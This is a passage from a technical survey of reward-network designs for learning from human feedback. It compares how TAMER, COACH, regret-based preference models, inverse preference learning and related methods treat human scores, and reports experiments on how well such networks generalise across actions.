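A reward network with one output per action can have exactly the same layers as a Q-network. Deep TAMER's two hidden layers and four outputs could be used unchanged to predict Q-values for Bowling. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained one network of each kind for the same agent, both with a single hidden layer of 100 units. The two kinds differ in their target, the number each output is trained to match.

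### Two update rules

Write θ for the network's weights, α for the size of a gradient step and ∇ for the rate at which a prediction changes with the weights. When a person gives the score h to action a in state s, a reward network R changes by

θ ← θ + α (h − R(s,a)) ∇R(s,a)

When the environment pays a reward r and moves the agent to state s′, a Q-network changes by

θ ← θ + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)) ∇Q(s,a)

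where max picks the highest prediction over the actions a′ available in s′. In both rules, the bracket is the target minus the current prediction. If the action ends the run, the Q-network's target is just r. Setting γ to 0 and putting h in place of r turns the second rule into the first, which is how Knox and Stone made TAMER from a standard program.

A person's score stays fixed once given, but the Q-network's target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so the target changes as that estimate improves.

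Suppose an agent has two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. "Wait" gives 0 now and leads to a state where the only action gives 10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 1 for "Take" and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for "Wait". An agent that compares only immediate rewards chooses "Take". A Q-network whose predictions all start at 0 also favors "Take" at first, because its target for "Wait" is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. That target reaches 9 only after the network has learned to predict 10 for the next state.

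A person who understands the task would praise waiting the first time they saw it. An agent can pick the right action just by comparing the outputs of a network trained on that praise, because the person has already considered what happens later. If the same network were trained on the environment's immediate rewards, the agent would pick the wrong action however well the network fitted them. So whether an agent can act directly on a reward network depends on what the labels measure. The table gives the labels for this example under several interpretations.

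| What the label measures | Take | Wait | Action with the higher label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Take |
| Q-value | 1 | 9 | Wait |
| Advantage, if the agent now always takes | 0 | 8 | Wait |
| Advantage, if the agent now chooses at random | −4 | 4 | Wait |
| Advantage, if the agent now always waits | −8 | 0 | Wait |

### Feedback as reward

If human scores are rewards, the agent should add them up over time. Doing so is a serious mistake if the scores are closer to Q-values, because the sum then counts the same future rewards repeatedly. In the cleaning robot's top left corner, moving right has a Q-value of 9, and moving back again has a Q-value of 8.1. An agent that treated these numbers as rewards would get 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for docking, and about 86 for stepping back and forth forever.

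Milder scores can cause the same failure if people praise more than they criticise. For example, a trainer might give 1 for each move towards the dock and −0.5 for each move away.

| Discount factor | Return for docking | Return for stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The best policy switches at a discount factor of about 0.82. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call such loops "positive circuits". They found that in tasks that end at a goal, agents had to discount future human reward heavily to do what the trainer wanted. TAMER uses the most extreme discount factor, 0, at which an agent makes the same choice whether it treats feedback as reward or as a judgement of the action.

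Heavy discounting makes the agent depend on the trainer to point out every good move. Loops can earn more than reaching the goal partly because the praise stops once the goal is reached. If someone puts the cleaning robot back in the corner after each docking and the run continues, repeatedly going to the dock earns 1 on every step, for a return of 10, well above 2.9. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) let the run continue after the goal in this way and found that it reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Their agents, which used a method called VI-TAMER, could then look ahead successfully using a trainer's rewards.

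VI-TAMER updates its estimates for every state in each sweep. When Knox and Stone updated states near the agent more often than distant ones, the mostly positive feedback caused problems even in tasks that never end. Deep reinforcement learning also learns mainly from the states that the agent visits, so VI-TAMER's success may not carry over.

### Feedback as advantage

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's scores depend on how the learner has been behaving. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two runs, each dog either cut across the forbidden squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the detour. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers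 compared the scores for the first step of the third run, which was the same move from the same square for every dog.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step | What an advantage would be |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

The scores clearly depended on the dog's earlier behaviour, which rules out a fixed reward or a fixed Q-value for this step. The advantage explains them only partly. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than its policy, yet people punished it no less than a good dog that got worse, and the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. People may compare the dog with both its past behaviour and the behaviour they want.

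MacGlashan and colleagues argue that advantage-like feedback is also useful. Praise fades as the agent adopts a good action, so the trainer can stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over. The trainer can also praise a second-best action while the agent is still doing something worse, then criticize it once the agent has learned to do better.

A reward network that stores all its labels cannot represent this change. Suppose a trainer scores the take-or-wait agent by its advantage. If the agent always takes the 1 at first, the label for taking is 0. If it later always waits, the label for waiting is also 0. A network trained only on those labels learns to predict 0 for both actions, although waiting is worth 8 more.

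COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, uses each label to change the policy directly. It is based on *actor-critic* methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a value network, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the predicted value of a state, and on average it equals the advantage if V is accurate. COACH replaces the critic with the person. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, the update is

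θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

where f is the person's feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. There is no reward network and no value network.

Suppose a TAMER network predicts 5 for staying still and 3 for driving forward, after a trainer rewarded staying with many quick button presses. The robot stays, and the trainer presses once, for a score of 1. Training moves the prediction for staying towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot drives forward, so praise for staying has made it leave. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this behaviour reliably on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

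The researchers also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. Both methods used the same kind of linear function of the same image features, so the architecture does not explain the difference. The timing of credit might explain it, because COACH could apply its largest reward to a long stretch of past behaviour, while TAMER spread each score over steps from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The trainer was one of the researchers.

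COACH spreads credit using an *eligibility trace*, a running total of past gradients in which older steps count for less. Feedback on a later step therefore also changes the policy for earlier steps. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with this trace converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The proof uses the fact that the advantages of future actions average to zero under the current policy, so crediting them to earlier steps adds noise to the policy updates but does not bias them.

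### Deep COACH and Deep TAMER with the same layers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to image input in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, a frozen encoder reduced each screen image to 100 features. Feedback trained only two small layers of at most 30 hidden units, which gave the probabilities of moving forward, rotating left and rotating right.

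A Deep TAMER agent built for comparison had a reward network identical to the policy network except for the last operation. The policy network ends in a *softmax*, which turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, while the reward network outputs predicted scores. The same layers can thus serve as a policy, a reward network or a Q-network, depending on the training target and how the agent uses the outputs.

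Both agents learned to walk to a gold block after a few attempts, though Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed. The second task was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned it within 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 signals. It sometimes forgot part of the task but usually recovered. Deep TAMER stopped often, sometimes forgot the task permanently, and could get stuck turning left and right.

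Arumugam and colleagues attribute the turning to overlapping credit windows, because a score for one rotation also applied to the opposite rotation just before it. The fault lies in how Deep TAMER assigned scores to steps, and it could occur even if people's feedback did not depend on the policy. The two agents also used different optimisers, and Deep COACH had an extra term that kept its action probabilities close together so that a little feedback could change its choice. The researchers ran the second task three times, and two of them were the trainers. The experiment shows that the layers were adequate for both methods, but not why one did better.

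### Comparisons as regret

COACH measures an action against the agent's current policy. The *regret* model measures it against the best possible policy, and applies to comparisons of clips. The regret of a clip is the return that the agent gave up by not acting optimally, which is the sum of the negated advantages under the best policy. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, this equals

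regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. In one clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Applying the formula to the regrets gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would do.

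*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model predicted human choices better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned under it produced better policies. The study left deep networks to future work. The SP3O paper objects that people often do not know the best policy and so cannot judge how far a clip falls short of it. This objection is stronger for a many-jointed robot than for a small grid.

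Most systems still model human choices using summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if people choose by regret, so that their choices depend on sums of advantages, the usual loss makes the network learn those advantages, even if the designer calls its output a reward. AIRL's unrestricted network learned something similar from demonstrations.

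Using exact advantages as rewards does no harm in the original environment. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent gets it by always choosing the best action, whatever the discount factor. In the take-or-wait example, the rewards would be −8 and 0, and the agent would wait even with a discount factor of 0. It could skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest output.

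Knox and colleagues also used learned advantages, which contain errors, as rewards for Q-learning in 100 small tasks. The agents learned faster than with the true reward because the reward at each step already showed whether the action was good. This may explain why systems that assume people choose by summed reward often work well even if people do not.

An error in the constant offset can still do harm when the agent's actions determine when a run ends. In the task where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so stepping away and back loses 2. If the network's outputs are all 1.1 too high, each such loop gains 0.2, and an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of the outputs will loop forever. An agent that picks the action with the highest output at each step is unaffected, because the error raises every action's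 output equally.

Across 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned network's outputs as rewards to sum over time with agents that chose the action with the highest output. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better method could be predicted from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. If the total was positive, agents that summed the outputs never finished, which was right for some tasks and wrong for others.

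The researchers recommend extending clips past the end of a run with steps that have a reward of 0. These steps give the network a fixed reference point, and they moved the highest output in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a similar benefit with human data. When the researchers fitted summed rewards, adding artificial comparisons that help to fix the offset led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset.

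Under the regret model, the network has to estimate an advantage, which depends on the action as well as the state. A network that takes only observations as input, like the one Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, can approximate the advantage only to the extent that the latest images show what the agent has just done.

### Rewards from differences in utility

The change in an observation-only network's output from one moment to the next can still indicate how good an action was. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used this idea for an agent that followed spoken-style instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, in a simulated playhouse.

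The team thought that two open-ended episodes with different rooms and instructions would be hard to compare, so they asked people to watch one episode and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards. They collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes, an average of 14 per five-minute episode. They assumed that a person preferred the later of two moments if the marks between them were positive, and the earlier one if the marks were negative. They discarded pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

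The network reads the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs one number, the *utility* U. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the utilities of the two moments. The agent's reward for a step is then

r = U(next moment) − U(this moment)

If the utility rises from 2 to 5 when the agent picks up the right object and falls back to 2 when the agent drops it, the rewards are 3 and −3. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the object therefore earns no net reward, unlike the loops that exploit a trainer's praise. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, and any constant offset in U cancels.

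The utility therefore behaves more like a value than a reward. If a task gives no reward until the end, has no discounting and has deterministic transitions, the change in the optimal policy's value from one step to the next equals the advantage of the action taken. A single network that does not take the action as a separate input can then supply the kind of feedback that COACH takes from a person, provided the observations show what the action did.

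The team took an agent trained to imitate people and trained it further with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. In live sessions, the resulting agent succeeded about 92% as often as people in the same role. It succeeded at placing one object next to another roughly twice as often as the imitation agent. On six automatically scored tasks, it also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

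These gains show that the learned reward was useful, but not that taking differences was the reason. In a preliminary test that came closer to isolating a design choice, the team kept the rest of the network but replaced the utility output with a prediction of whether a person would make a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each step. Agents trained on this version did worse, possibly because the exact moment when someone clicks is partly arbitrary, and the utility version only has to get the order right.

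### Keeping a feedback network and a Q-network apart

When the environment also supplies a reward, an agent can train one network on each signal and combine their outputs. In DQN-TAMER, a feedback network H learns from human scores using Deep TAMER's method, and a Q-network learns from the environment's reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s,a) + α_h H(s,a)

Both weights start at 1. The weight on H is multiplied by 0.9999 after every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and eventually to almost nothing.

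In the take-or-wait example, suppose the Q-network has learned only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, and the person's scores are −1 for taking and 1 for waiting. The combined values are 0 and 1, so the agent waits and discovers the reward of 10. Once the Q-network predicts 1 and 9, the agent waits even without the person's scores. Human feedback affects where the agent explores, but it never enters the Q-network's targets, so it cannot create a positive circuit there.

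The two outputs must be on comparable scales. Feedback scores in DQN-TAMER are −1 or 1, while the environment's rewards can be any size. Arakawa and colleagues tested the method in a small maze, where the reward for reaching the goal was 1, and in a taxi game, where the reward for delivering a passenger was 20. With equal starting weights, a trained Q-network would outweigh the feedback much sooner in the taxi game.

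A program provided the feedback, which was positive for any move that reduced the distance to the target. The program could delay a signal by up to two steps or leave it out. Averaged over 30 runs, DQN-TAMER did better than both Deep TAMER and a Q-network alone. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment.

Arakawa and colleagues also tried adding the scores to the environment's reward and training a single Q-network on the sum. This helped when feedback was immediate, but when feedback was delayed, it did about as well as training without feedback. The comparison with DQN-TAMER does not isolate the benefit of a second network, because DQN-TAMER also spread each score over recent steps to allow for delays, and the single network did not.

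### Recovering the reward from a Q-network

A system that learns from comparisons usually trains a reward network first and then a value network on its predictions. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward network. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so for a fixed policy the reward follows by subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

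If the next state is uncertain, V(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states. In the take-or-wait example, the recovered rewards are correct: 1 − 0 = 1 for taking and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for waiting. Inverse preference learning (IPL) puts the recovered rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the Q-network until the sums of these rewards predict people's choices. It alternates these adjustments with updates that move V towards the value of the best policy.

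The undetermined offset causes more trouble here than in a separate reward network because it also shifts the Q-values, which can keep growing during training. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of the recovered reward. Without it, the average score on a simulated hopping task fell from 74 to 10, and the success rate at moving a can with a robot arm fell from 58% to 14%.

They compared IPL with a conventional reward network, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, settings and human comparisons. The conventional system had 348,426 parameters in total and IPL had 278,537, about 20% fewer. Of the eight tasks, these four show the range of results:

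| Task | With a reward network | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, data from early training | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, data including expert play | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, data from early training | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Moving a can, data from several people | 53.6 | 57.6 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal or better on six of the eight tasks. Its results also varied less from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. Since so much else was the same, this is good evidence that a separate reward network is not always needed when the data is fixed in advance. It does not show that removing the network generally improves performance.

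Tuning mattered at least as much. In an earlier study, the conventional reward network scored 11.6 on the first task in the table. Hejna and Sadigh raised the score to 70.2 by tuning the network carefully and training it on random sections of the clips. A comparison with the earlier result alone would have made IPL look far better than it was.

IPL had a clearer advantage with very small networks. When both systems had about 14,000 parameters, the one with a separate reward network could not fit the data well. IPL's disadvantage is that one Q-network has to match people's choices while the policy that defines its values is still changing. On some tasks, performance peaked and then declined. IPL also assumes that people choose by summed reward, so it does not avoid the problem that Knox and colleagues describe.

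### Learning from clips without either network

SP3O trains a policy from comparisons of clips without a reward network or a value network. It assumes that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards, with later ones discounted, and then adding their estimate of how well the agent would do after the clip if it carried on in the same way. This requires people to know less than the regret model does, since they have to predict only the behaviour they are watching.

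The method needs to know how much better one clip is, which a single choice cannot show. It therefore asks for several judgements of the same pair and reverses the Bradley–Terry formula. If 73% of the answers favour clip 1, the estimated difference is D = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. The loss for the pair, leaving out a limit on how far the policy can move in one update, is

loss = −D × ρ₁ × ρ₂

Here ρ₁ is the probability of clip 1's actions under the policy in training, divided by their probability under the policy that produced the clip. ρ₂ is the same ratio for clip 2, but it uses the previous version of the policy in place of the one in training and stays fixed during the update. When D is positive, training lowers the loss by making clip 1's actions more likely. The program also uses each pair in reverse order, with −D, which makes clip 2's actions less likely.

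The best clip length depends on two sources of error. With short clips, much of each judgement is a guess about the future. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces an error in that guess to 96% of its size with 5-step clips and to 61% with 50-step clips. But longer clips give fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing. The bound on the resulting sampling error grows with the square root of clip length, so it is about three times as large at 50 steps as at 5. In tests on a simulated runner, the best length increased with the amount of viewing, as this analysis predicts.

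In the longest runs tested on three simulated robots, SP3O beat three other methods that also use no reward model, for at least one choice of clip length. Each result is an average over 100 training runs. The experiments do not include a system with a reward network, so they cannot show whether leaving it out helps or hurts.

The SP3O experiments show how much feedback a reward network can save. In them, a program judged each pair 50 times. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, equal viewing time comes to 900 pairs per policy update, or 4.5 million answers over the 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 human comparisons for a robot task, because their reward network could score new behaviour without new comparisons. The SP3O paper acknowledges that its method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggests using rules, an AI judge or a learned model of people's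 preferences to supply it.

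## Generalising from few judgements

A few hundred judgements cannot cover every action in every situation, so a reward network has to generalise from them to cases that nobody has judged. How much a judgement about one action affects the prediction for another depends on which weights the two predictions share.

### What one label changes

Suppose a simulated car has five actions: steer left, steer slightly left, go straight, steer slightly right and steer right. In a left-hand bend, a trainer gives "steer left" a score of 1. "Steer slightly left" probably deserves a similar score, but "steer right" does not.

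With one output per action, training on a label for "steer left" changes that action's final weights and the layers that all actions share. The predictions for other actions change too, as "up" did when the trainer praised "bowl". Whether a prediction rises or falls depends on that action's own final weights, which start out random. "Up" had a final weight of 0.4, so its prediction rose from 0.4 to 0.42. With a final weight of −0.4, it would have fallen from −0.4 to −0.42. Praise for "steer left" could therefore raise the prediction for "steer right" and lower the one for "steer slightly left", the opposite of what the trainer would want. Once "steer left" and "steer slightly left" have similar final weights, a label for one will move both predictions in the same direction, but each action needs its own labels before that happens.

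An action-input network can share a label between similar actions from the start if their codes are similar. Steering angles have a natural order, so the designer can code the five actions as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a single state, the simplest network of this kind predicts b + v × code. With a one-hot code, it predicts b plus a separate v for each action. If all these weights start at 0, a gradient step of size 0.1 gives these predictions:

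| Action | Numerical code | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slightly left | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly right | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0 | 0.2 |

The one-hot code carries no information about which actions are similar, so praise for "left" affects the predicted reward for "right" as much as for "slightly left". A learned embedding, like the one in Peschl and colleagues' reward network, starts with the same problem because each action's list of numbers is initially random. Training can make the lists for similar actions alike, but only after people have judged both actions.

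A numerical code for actions can also make the network generalise wrongly. If the road forks around a tree, left and right are both good and straight is bad, but the formula b + v × code always scores straight halfway between the other two. A network with hidden layers can represent a lower score for straight, but until it has enough labels to learn this, praise for left and right also raises the score for driving straight into the tree.

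### How well separate outputs generalise

In *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022) measured how much a Q-network with one output per action generalises across actions. They added copies of the actions to simple control tasks, so that several outputs had the same meaning. They then compared an ordinary Q-network with an "oracle" that knew which actions matched and updated all the matching outputs whenever the agent tried one of them.

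On three tasks with five copies of each action, the ordinary network took at most twice as long to learn as the oracle. If it had shared nothing between copies, it should have taken about five times as long. The test closest to the steering example added weaker versions of each action to Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. Learning took about twice as long as with the original actions, but the ordinary network learned about as fast as the oracle.

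The ordinary network did much worse with more actions. In Pendulum, it clearly fell behind with 15 copies of each action, and with 50 it also ended with a worse policy. The oracle still learned as well as it had on the original task. Zhou and colleagues also tested six Atari games, giving the agent either all 18 joystick actions or five copies of each useful one. In most of the games, this agent did much worse than one with only the useful actions.

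Treating actions as similar can make a network perform worse. In another test, each added action carried out one of the original actions at random, and the oracle treated all the added actions as identical. The oracle did worse than the ordinary network on two of the three tasks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the added actions often had opposite effects, so sharing updates between them also disturbed the predictions for the original actions. A poorly chosen action code could cause a similar problem.

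Applying these results to reward networks is an inference, and a reward network could be affected by many actions either less or more than a Q-network. A Q-network's target uses the highest prediction over all actions, which tends to be an overestimate, especially when there are more actions. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of the slower learning. A reward network trained on human scores has no such maximum in its targets, so having many actions might slow its learning less. But a reward network may get only 1,000 labels in total, while a Q-network gets new data every time the agent acts, so the reward network has less chance to learn which outputs belong together. The experiments also did not include an action-input network, so they show how much improved sharing could help, but not whether moving the action to the input would provide it.

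### Interference between actions

Sharing weights can also let irrelevant information affect a prediction. In Bester and colleagues' Platform experiment, where one Q-network read the distances for all three moves, the predicted value of running depended on how far the agent would have leapt. In one state they examined, the agent should run because leaping would kill it. By the end of 80,000 episodes, far more behaviour than people could judge, the network chose to run whatever the leap distance, although its other predictions still varied with that distance.

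Bester and colleagues also tried a separate network for each action. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists this option alongside a single network with one output per action. The table gives averages over 30 runs. The Platform column shows average return, and the other two show the share of attempts in which the agent scored a goal.

| Design | Platform | Robot Soccer Goal | Half Field Offense |
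|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all distances at once | 0.964 | 0.701 | 0.883 |
| A separate network for each move | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| One network, one pass for each move | 0.987 | 0.789 | 0.913 |

In Half Field Offense, the hardest of the three tasks, the separate networks learned quickly at first but then levelled off well below the single network, even though the single network suffered from interference. Bester and colleagues think this is probably because the separate networks could not share features and had more weights to train. The settings may also have contributed, since they had tuned them for the single network. Running one network once per move did best on all three tasks. Its lead over the ordinary single network is clear in Robot Soccer Goal, but small compared with the variation between runs in the other two tasks.

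Splitting up a reward network would probably do more harm when it is trained on only a few hundred labels, because each part would have to learn its features from a subset of them. Nobody has tested this with human judgements.

### Actions that nobody has tried

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a Q-network to swing up and balance a pole on a real motorised cart. The network took the action, a target speed for the cart, as a numeric input. The only speeds used during training were −300, 0 and 300. They then let the agent choose from 33 speeds between −500 and 500 without further training.

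The agent used the new speeds to make small corrections while balancing, so the pole's deviation from upright fell from 1.24 to 0.77 degrees. It also used the higher speeds to swing the pole up faster, though less reliably. A network with three outputs could not have used the other 30 speeds, because it would have had no predictions for them.

Many actions have no natural scale, but a network can learn to describe them from their effects. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in puzzles where an agent places tools, such as trampolines and conveyor belts, to guide a ball to a goal. One network converted data on how a test ball moved when it met each tool into a short list of numbers. The policy then scored each available tool using that tool's list and the current state, much as an action-input network would. The policy was tested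 with tools that it had never used in training.

In one puzzle, an ordinary policy with one output per tool needed about 3 million steps of practice with the new tools to match this performance. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary policy that had already practised the puzzle with the old tools and needed only a new final layer, which still took more than a million steps. The advantage of the tool descriptions gradually shrank as the new tools became less like the old ones.

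The descriptions did not help much unless the policy learned to use them. Jain and colleagues also trained an ordinary policy and, in the tests, replaced each tool it chose with the new tool whose description was most similar. The ordinary policy did well in training but poorly with new tools. Their own policy also did worse with new tools if every training tool was available in every episode, because it came to rely on particular ones. They therefore gave it a random selection of the training tools in each episode.

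This policy learned from millions of steps with an automatic reward, whereas a reward network would have far fewer examples from which to learn how a tool's description affects its score. However, the descriptions came from watching the tools, so they would require no human judgements.

### No direct comparison in reward networks

No published experiment appears to have trained a per-action-output network and an action-input network on the same human judgements and then used each to train the same kind of agent. The closest evidence comes from Q-learning and text generation.

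Lange and colleagues compared the two designs for Q-learning on the real cart and kept the rest of the setup the same. Training produced its best policy after an average of 93 episodes over five runs with the action as an input, and 115 episodes over three runs with one output per action. The difference was not statistically significant, and the final policies were about equally good. With only three actions, there was little to gain from sharing, so this was a weak test of generalisation across actions.

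*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) compares two reward model designs, used to guide a language model's choice of words rather than to train an agent. At each step, the system adds the reward model's scores to the language model's scores for possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. RAD-V takes the text and a candidate token as input, so it runs once per candidate. RAD-Q takes only the text as input and scores every token at once. The two designs were about equally good at avoiding toxic language and controlling sentiment.

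The RAD-Q model in this comparison learned by imitating RAD-V's scores, so the result shows that a network with one output per token can represent what RAD-V learned. It does not show that such a network would learn as much from the same labels.

RAD-Q's outputs also share more than Deep TAMER's do. Its prediction is

r = h·w + h·We

where h is the list of features for the text, e is the token's embedding from a language model, and w and W are weights shared by all tokens. A label for one token changes W, which also changes the predictions for tokens with similar embeddings. A designer could do the same for the car by calculating each action's final weights from its steering angle. The network would then give one output per action and still treat "left" and "slightly left" as similar. For generalisation across actions, a useful description of the actions may therefore matter more than whether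 they enter at the input or the output.

Troshin and colleagues also prove a limit on RAD-Q. Its predictions form a table with one row for each text and one column for each token. If h contains d numbers, the table's *rank*, the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, cannot exceed d. If each surname is acceptable only after one particular first name, fitting that rule exactly can take as many patterns as there are surnames, which may be more than d. In their datasets of online comments and product reviews, however, fewer than d patterns were enough for a close fit.

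### Learning features without labels

An agent produces far more behaviour than people can judge, and a network can learn features from the unjudged behaviour. Deep TAMER's encoder did this by learning to reconstruct images. Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, uses every step the agent has taken to train features of the state and action that predict the features of the next state. One linear layer on top of these features is then enough to predict the reward.

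The prediction task should help with the steering problem even if the action codes are one-hot. "Left" and "slightly left" have similar consequences, so learning to predict them tends to give the two actions similar features, and a judgement about one then affects the predicted reward for the other. But the prediction task doesn't train the network to distinguish between hitting one wall and hitting another if the robot ends up in the same state, so the network would have to learn that difference from the judgements.

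Metcalf and colleagues added REED to PEBBLE and used a program to compare 50-step clips. The table shows the agent's performance as a fraction of what it achieved with the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
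| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

In two-legged walking, 100 comparisons with REED gave a score of 0.78, slightly higher than the score from 500 comparisons without it. The benefit was less consistent with PrefPPO, which trains the policy with a different algorithm. On a running task with 50 comparisons, PrefPPO scored 0.50 alone and 0.47 with REED.

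REED also required changing the reward network to have separate layers for the state and the action. Metcalf and colleagues tested this change without the prediction task and found that it did not account for the improvement, which indicates that the gain came from the extra training. Few other results isolate a change in a reward network's architecture.

The form of the prediction task matters too. The results in the table come from a version in which the network picks the true next state from several candidates. Another version only made the predicted and actual features point in the same direction, and it often failed on the robot-arm tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the states there were so similar that the network could succeed at the prediction task without learning anything useful.

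*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports less success with two other ways of learning features. Image layers pretrained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and layers with random weights slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. A semi-supervised method, which learns from unlabelled game images by encouraging consistent predictions, brought little improvement and made training less stable. The paper suggests that the reward may not vary smoothly with what is on the screen. For instance, a ball just in front of the paddle and a ball just past it look almost the same but should receive very different rewards.

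REED may have worked better because it learned from the consequences of actions in the task itself, whereas photographs contain no information about how a game works. But REED's networks also read short lists of measurements instead of images, and its largest gains came with 500 comparisons or fewer, while the Atari study used at least 1,100. Metcalf and colleagues left tests on images to future work. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also combines human comparisons with features learned without rewards, to reduce the number of labels needed when learning from a fixed dataset.

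### Why label counts cannot rank architectures

The number of labels each study used is not a reliable way to compare designs, because studies can also differ in how they train the agent. The reward network in the Atari study had the same layers as Christiano and colleagues' Atari network, but its agent learned through Q-learning instead of A3C. The table compares scores achieved without demonstrations.

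| Game | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

With about 3,300 labels, A3C scored more than twice as high as Q-learning in BeamRider but zero in Enduro. Doubling the labels for Q-learning lowered its scores in BeamRider and Qbert. Since results vary this much with almost the same reward network, a difference in label counts between two studies is very weak evidence about their architectures.

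The labels also differ in what they provide and how long they take to give. One Deep TAMER signal provides 76 training examples, while one Atari comparison covers 50 steps but records only which clip was better. At the Atari study's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 would take about nine hours, whereas a Deep TAMER trainer gives around 1,000 signals in 15 minutes. Results also vary widely by task, even with the same method and kind of label. PEBBLE reached 74% of the true-reward performance with 500 comparisons in two-legged walking, but only 66% with 10,000 in button pressing.

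## Stability when a policy trains on the learned reward

When a system trains a reward network and a separate policy together, each affects how the other learns. New labels alter the reward, so the policy has to learn a slightly different task. The policy then visits different states, and the reward network has to score behaviour unlike anything people have judged. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on learned rewards was less stable and produced more varied results than training on the true reward.

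### Which agents have the problem

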